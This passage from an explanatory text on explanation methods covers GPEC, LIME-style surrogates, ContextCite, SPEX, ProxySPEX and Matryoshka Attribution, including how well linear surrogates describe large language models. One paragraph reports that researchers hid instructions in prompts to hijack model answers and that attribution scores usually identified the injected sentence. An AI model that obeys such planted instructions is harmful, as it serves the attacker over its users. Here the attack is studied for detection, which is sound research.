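The fall in GPEC mostly confirms that it responds to simpler boundaries, as it was designed to do. The BayesLIME column is more independent evidence because it doesn't use the boundary. BayesLIME's uncertainty fell substantially for the networks but hardly changed for two of the three sets of trees. Even the large falls are ambiguous, because a penalty on weights can shrink the attributions, which would also shrink their errors. For a larger network trained on colour photographs, GPEC stayed almost constant, at 0.029 without the weight penalty and 0.028 with the strongest one.

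Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, trained networks both to be accurate and to have a high correlation between two explanations, the gradient and Integrated Gradients. They measured the share of feature pairs that two explanations put in the same order, which would be 50% for random rankings. On Californian housing data, this share rose from 87% to 96% for the two methods used in training. It also rose from 56% to 79% for SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training did not use. On electricity data, accuracy fell by less than two percentage points, and on all three of their datasets the networks remained more accurate than a linear model.

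The training also made the networks more linear. Schwarzschild and colleagues took flat slices through the input space, each passing through three data points, and fitted a linear function to the network's output on each slice. The fit improved as they put more emphasis on agreement between methods. Penalising large weights instead increased linearity by a similar amount but hardly improved agreement.

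Making a network linear can't remove the disagreement between slopes and contributions, so training for agreement must also change something else. For example, it might make the network rely heavily on a few features, which would then rank first by both slope and contribution.

Schwarzschild and colleagues checked that training for agreement had not made the methods agree on meaningless explanations. They added random features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared among an explanation's top five features. For LIME on the electricity data, this happened in 11.8% of cases with ordinary training and 9.1% with training for agreement, compared with over 98% for a random ranking. The explanations still separated useful features from noise, but the test can't show whether they ranked the useful features correctly.

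### A stable explanation can be wrong

Explanations can be stable and consistent without being correct. A method that returns 3 and −2 for every model and every input gives explanations that never vary between runs or between neighbouring inputs, and it agrees with any other method that does the same. Those values are the correct slopes of f(x) = 3x1 − 2x2. But the slopes of h(x) = 3x1 − 2x2 + 4x1x2 at the input (2, 1) are 7 and 6, so both values are wrong, and the second has the wrong sign.

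Stability is a sensible test of slopes for linear models, but not for nonlinear ones. A linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so an explanation whose slopes vary must be wrong. In h, the slope of x1 rises from 7 to 11 when x2 rises from 1 to 2, so an accurate explanation has to vary too. A test that penalised this change would favour the constant, inaccurate explanation.

*A Learning Theoretic Perspective on Local Explainability* (Li, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2020) describes a similar conflict between stability and fit. It studies methods that fit a simple model around each input using a limited set of real cases. Such a model may fit those cases well but fail on new ones nearby. The paper's bound on this loss of fit contains a factor that grows as the neighbourhoods around the inputs overlap less. With 10,000 training cases, the factor ranges from 1, if every input has the same neighbourhood,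 to 100, if no two neighbourhoods overlap.

Wide neighbourhoods therefore make an explanation's accuracy on new cases easier to predict, and Li and colleagues confirmed this on real regression data. But they usually also make the simple model less accurate. If every input has the same neighbourhood, every input can get the same explanation, which is as stable as possible but may fit the model being explained badly.

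Instability can still reveal an error if the explanations are meant to estimate the same number. If two runs of LIME give coefficients of 3 and 5 for the same feature, at least one differs by at least 1 from the value LIME would return with unlimited samples. The same reasoning applies to SmoothGrad and C-LIME on a model without jumps, since they estimate the same average slope. It does not apply to a gradient and a SHAP value, or to the gradients at two different inputs, because those numbers can differ even when they are all correct.

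## Do linear surrogates describe what large language models do?

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. To explain a response, researchers often treat pieces of the prompt, such as words, sentences or whole documents, as the features. They delete some of the pieces, record how the model's output changes, and fit a surrogate that predicts the output based on which pieces remain. A linear surrogate gives each piece one coefficient, so it can be accurate only if the effects of the pieces roughly add up.

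### Deleting sentences at random

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, use this approach to find which sentences in a supplied text led a model to make a particular statement:

1. Split the text into sentences and delete each one with probability one half.
2. Compute the probability p that the model gives to its original statement when it sees only the remaining sentences.
3. Convert p to log odds, because a linear function can go below 0 or above 1 and a probability can't.
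4. Repeat these steps 32 or more times, starting from the full text each time.
5. Fit a linear surrogate to the log odds with the lasso, which sets most of the coefficients to zero.

This is roughly LIME without the extra weight on copies close to the original. Each coefficient therefore again compares the average output with a piece to the average output without it, apart from the effects of sampling and the lasso penalty.

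In one example, Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of deleting both was about the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone. A linear surrogate fitted to only 32 deletions therefore described the model well.

Ordinary regression would need at least 99 deletions to find 98 coefficients and a constant. If the log odds are a linear function of only k of the d sentences, the lasso needs on the order of k log d deletions.

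The logarithm comes from chance correlations. Suppose only one sentence matters. Over n random deletions, the presence of any other sentence will have a correlation of about 1/√n with the presence of that one. The largest of d such correlations is about √(2 log d / n), and the lasso can pick out the right sentence if this is well below 1. For 98 sentences and 32 deletions, it is about 0.5. Squaring the number of sentences to 9,604 would only double the deletions needed to keep it at 0.5, to 64. Because the researchers delete sentences independently, they also avoid the problem that closely correlated genes cause for the lasso.

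Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the surrogates on new random deletions, using news summaries and two sets of questions. They measured the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects. With 32 deletions, the surrogates matched or beat scores based on attention weights, gradients or similarity of meaning, and more deletions improved them further. The method also beat the alternatives on Llama-3-70B, the largest model they tried. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) applies the same method to single tokens.

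The rank correlations were lower when the pieces were single words. Cohen-Wang and colleagues suggest this may be because a statement depends on many words, or because words depend on one another more than sentences do.

The surrogate works best when one piece of the text dominates. Cohen-Wang and colleagues hid instructions in texts to hijack the model's answer, then checked which sentence had the highest coefficient. The hidden instruction ranked first in 90 of 91 successful attacks on Llama-3-8B. For the smaller Phi-3-mini, it ranked first in 90% of one set of about 20 attacks and 85% of another.

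One of the misses was arguably correct. The attack was meant to make Phi-3-mini refuse to summarise an article about a town, but the top sentence described a man who had set himself on fire, and Phi-3-mini refused even without the attack.

### Two documents that matter only together

Suppose a prompt contains three documents. The first names the director of a film, the second gives that director's birthplace, and the user asks where the director of the film was born. The model needs both documents to answer. The third document helps a little on its own. Let v1, v2 and v3 be 1 if a document is present and 0 if it is not, and suppose the log odds of the right answer, measured from their value with no documents, are

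4v1v2 + v3.

Suppose instead that the first two documents each contain the full answer. The table omits the third document and compares each model with its best linear surrogate.

| Documents present | Both needed | Linear surrogate | Either is enough | Linear surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Both | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

The surrogate gives each document a coefficient of 2 in both cases, and only the constant differs. A user who sees only the coefficients can't tell whether the documents complement or duplicate each other. Yet deleting the first document from the full prompt lowers the log odds by 4 when the documents are complements and by 0 when they are duplicates.

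Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect linear surrogates to fail when many sources repeat the same information. Like Han and colleagues, they advise users to check the surrogate on new deletions, but this check also fails with enough repetition. If ten sentences state the same fact, a random deletion removes all ten only once in 1,024 tries. The surrogate gives each sentence a coefficient of about 0.008 instead of 2, and a few dozen new deletions would almost certainly not reveal the problem.

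Some interactions come from the deletions themselves. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, John lives in Boston, Charlie lives in New York, and "he" sometimes visits San Francisco. Deleting the sentence about Charlie makes "he" refer to John, which changes the meaning of a sentence that remains.

The method can also miss indirect effects. If a model writes that someone was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the second statement follows from the first, so the method may not attribute it to the source text. This could be a serious gap for models that write out long reasoning before they answer.

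### Products as features

Any function of pieces that are either present or absent is linear if we allow products of pieces as extra features. To see this for the three documents, let s1, s2 and s3 be 1 for a document that is present and −1 for one that is absent. When both documents are needed, the model becomes

1.5 + s1 + s2 + s1s2 + 0.5s3.

This is a linear model with s1s2 as one of its features. Under random deletion, the features are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, so each feature contributes its squared coefficient to the variance. The total variance is 1 + 1 + 1 + 0.25 = 3.25. An ordinary linear surrogate has no product terms, so it misses s1s2 and explains 2.25/3.25, or 69%, of the variance. When either document is enough, the coefficient of s1s2 is −1 instead of 1, and the ordinary linear surrogate misses this difference.

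Recovering the coefficients in this larger set of features therefore describes the model completely. But the coefficients depend on how we write the function, as they did for h. The first two documents each have an individual coefficient of 0 in the first formula, 4v1v2 + v3, and 1 in the second, so an explanation has to state which form it uses.

The main difficulty is that 100 pieces give about 79 million products of up to five pieces each. In theory, the lasso could find the few important products from a modest number of queries, because the number of queries it needs grows with the logarithm of the number of products, which is only about 18 here. But it would still have to include all 79 million products in its calculations.

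Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, avoid listing the products by borrowing from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message from a noisy signal:

1. Query the model on a structured set of 256 deletion patterns. A Fourier transform of the results gives 256 totals, each of which is the sum of many coefficients. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one large coefficient.
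2. Repeat with shifted patterns. Each shift flips the sign of a coefficient or leaves it alone, depending on which pieces are in its product.
3. Read the resulting sequence of signs as a code that identifies the product, and correct any errors in it.
4. Subtract the coefficients found so far from the totals, which may expose others, and repeat until no more appear.

Kang and colleagues prove that step 3 identifies the right product if the number of pieces in it plus the number of wrong signs is at most a chosen limit, which they set to five. The step can therefore identify a product of three pieces despite two wrong signs. The guarantee covers only this decoding step. They leave a theoretical analysis of the whole algorithm to future work, and warn that the algorithm can fail if the model doesn't have a few dominant coefficients. Their method replaces the assumption that the model is linear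 with the assumption that it is sparse in a larger set of features.

### How much do interactions improve the fit?

Kang and colleagues compared explanation methods on film reviews and on two sets of questions, DROP and HotpotQA. A small language model classified the reviews, and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters answered the questions. The table gives the share of variance in the model's output that each explanation predicted on 10,000 new random deletions per prompt. The linear surrogate in the table uses the same uniform deletions as ContextCite but a different penalty.

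| Data | Pieces in the prompt | Linear surrogate | SHAP | SPEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (words) | 8–15 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Reviews (words) | 64–127 | 0.66 | −1.17 | 0.87 |
| Reviews (words) | 1,024–2,047 | 0.59 | −17.31 | 0.71 |
| DROP (words) | 32–63 | 0.29 | −0.07 | 0.58 |
| DROP (words) | 512–1,023 | 0.48 | −0.23 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 8–15 | 0.38 | −1.09 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA (sentences) | 64–127 | 0.53 | −0.31 | 0.63 |

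Linear surrogates explained between 29% and 84% of the variance, with no consistent trend as prompts grew longer. This is compatible with the good results for ContextCite. A surrogate that explains half of the variance can still have a rank correlation of about 0.7 with the true effects, and many HotpotQA questions require the model to combine facts from several documents.

If the effects of the pieces added up, exact SHAP values would equal the linear coefficients and the two columns would match. SHAP's scores fall below zero because its values must sum to the difference in output between the full prompt and the empty one. Suppose ten sentences repeat the same fact, and any one of them is enough to raise the output from 0 to 4. SHAP gives each sentence a value of 0.4, so when half of them are removed, the SHAP values predict an output of 2, although it is still 4. Sampling error may lower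 the scores further on the longest prompts.

SPEX fits better than the linear surrogate in every row, but on the longer question-answering prompts it still leaves over a third of the variance unexplained. Its advantage shrinks on longer prompts, possibly because it finds a smaller share of the interactions there. For HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, a method that included interactions between every pair of sentences, but no larger groups, scored 0.59, slightly above SPEX's 0.57. Much of the gain from interactions may therefore come from pairs.

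The interactions SPEX finds can make sense to a reader. In "Her acting never fails to impress", linear methods credit "never" and "fails" separately with positive sentiment, but SPEX finds that they are positive as a pair. In HotpotQA, people marked the sentences needed for each answer, and SPEX's top interactions overlapped with those sentences more than other methods' top interactions did. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) questions this comparison because the human labels list the sentences without showing how they combine. It also notes that SPEX was tested on only a handful of datasets.

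Kang and colleagues also examined a trick version of the trolley problem in which the trolley is heading away from the people on the track. GPT-4o mini wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time when asked whether it was true that one should not pull the lever. SPEX found a harmful interaction between "pulling", "lever" and the two mentions of "trolley", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar puzzle. For the smaller Llama model, SPEX highlighted words in the last sentence, a remark about not having stretched. Deleting that sentence raised accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%, which supports the explanation.

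### Fewer queries

At its usual setting, SPEX needs 31,488 queries for a prompt of 100 pieces. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduces the number of queries about tenfold by assuming that interactions are hierarchical, meaning that if a product of three pieces matters, some of the smaller products within it usually matter too. The three-document model is hierarchical because s1, s2 and s1s2 all have non-zero coefficients.

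ProxySPEX fits boosted decision trees to the model's outputs on random deletions and calculates the trees' coefficients exactly. About 200 coefficients are enough to reproduce the trees' predictions. For 100 pieces, Butler and colleagues used between about 1,300 and 5,300 queries. ProxySPEX fitted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than the lasso on average. With so few queries, SPEX itself often did worse than the lasso. The lasso stopped improving as the number of queries grew, as we would expect if the rest of the variance came from interactions.

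The evidence for the hierarchy comes from 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images. When a product had one of the largest coefficients, over 80% of the products formed by removing one piece from it did too. The models were a small text classifier and an image-and-text model, neither of which generates text. ProxySPEX works well on Llama models, which suggests that the hierarchy also holds for them.

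Trees fit poorly when there is no hierarchy. If the output is s1s2 alone, deleting either piece makes no difference on average, so a tree that splits on one piece at a time doesn't reduce its error by splitting on either first. Butler and colleagues confirmed this weakness on simulated functions made only of products of five pieces. ProxySPEX has no recovery theorem of its own, and its coefficients describe the language model only as well as the trees do.

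### An attribution without completeness or linearity

Surrogates over the prompt don't show which parts of the network produced a response. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, rank internal components, such as single neurons or attention heads, which move information between tokens. They use pairs of prompts with different right answers, and train the ranking directly:

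1. Give every component a score of 0.
2. Choose at random how many components to keep, k.
3. Convert the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger weights for higher scores.
4. Run the network on the first prompt, but blend each component's activity with its activity on the second prompt. A weight of 1 keeps the original activity and 0 replaces it.
5. Adjust the scores to favour the first prompt's answer, and return to step 2.

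The scores satisfy neither completeness nor linearity. Adding 10 to every score leaves the weights unchanged, so the scores don't have to add up to a change in output. Linearity fails because, with a single component, the choice of k alone fixes the weight, and the score stays at 0. If linearity held, every component of an additive model would then score 0.

The method therefore can't recover coefficients even from a linear model. If one component adds 3 to the output and another adds 2, training ranks the first above the second, but the gap between their scores keeps growing as training continues, so only the order is meaningful. Yet the method is closely related to Integrated Gradients. Arora and colleagues prove that after one step of plain gradient descent, the expected scores are approximately a reweighted version of Integrated Gradients with the average subtracted.

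On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests whether a small set of components can reproduce a network's behaviour, the method ranked first with an average score of 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B. In separate tests, Arora and colleagues found that the method also beat Integrated Gradients and the other methods they tuned.

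The size of this lead is hard to interpret. The benchmark measures how strongly the kept components favour the right answer, with the full network set to 1. Subsets that matched the network at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 means that the kept components favoured the right answer far more strongly than the full network does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the score has no upper limit and add a measure called compactness, which is higher for small sets of components that still favour the right answer. On compactness, their standard method beat Integrated Gradients for some types of component and came close behind it for others. A version trained more on small sets came out ahead. Giving up the two axioms clearly did no harm here, but the advantage is smaller on compactness, which has an upper limit.

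### Are deep networks nearly linear inside?

A speculative blog post, *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, argues that networks represent concepts as directions in their internal activations. An activation is the output of a unit, and a layer's activations form a vector. The post gives several kinds of evidence:

- A linear classifier can often detect a concept, such as whether a statement is true, from the activations.
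- Researchers can often remove a concept by erasing a few directions.
- In some image generators, moving along a direction adds sunglasses or long hair to a face.
- Averaging the weights of models trained further from the same starting point often gives a working model.

The last item concerns the network's weights, so it is only indirect evidence about activations. Commenters on the post pointed to work showing that representations of concepts also have nonlinear parts. One noted that researchers know linear methods best and may find linear structure because they look for it. The post's author raises a similar possibility and guesses that representations are about 90% linear, but calls the number completely uncalibrated.

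Another commenter proposed checking whether a network's output for the sum of two inputs equals the sum of its outputs. The author replied that the claim was never about the mapping from input to output, "which is clearly nonlinear".

The three-document example shows how both can be true. Suppose a network has one activation that equals v1 and another that equals v2. A linear classifier can read perfectly from these whether each document is present. If the next layer computes

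4 × max(0, v1 + v2 − 1),

the result is 4 when both documents are present and 0 otherwise. A single ReLU unit has turned two perfectly linear representations into a pure interaction. The reverse is also possible, since a network could encode each document in a tangled way and still produce an output in which their effects add up. Evidence for linear directions inside a network therefore does not support using a linear surrogate for its prompt.

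It also doesn't show that the effects of internal components add up. Butler and colleagues switched off random sets of the 96 attention heads in three neighbouring layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and measured its accuracy on history questions. Interactions between heads accounted for a markedly larger share of the variation in accuracy in the deeper layers, especially interactions between heads in the same layer. When they used the fitted surrogates to choose which heads to remove, the model stayed more accurate with ProxySPEX than with the lasso.
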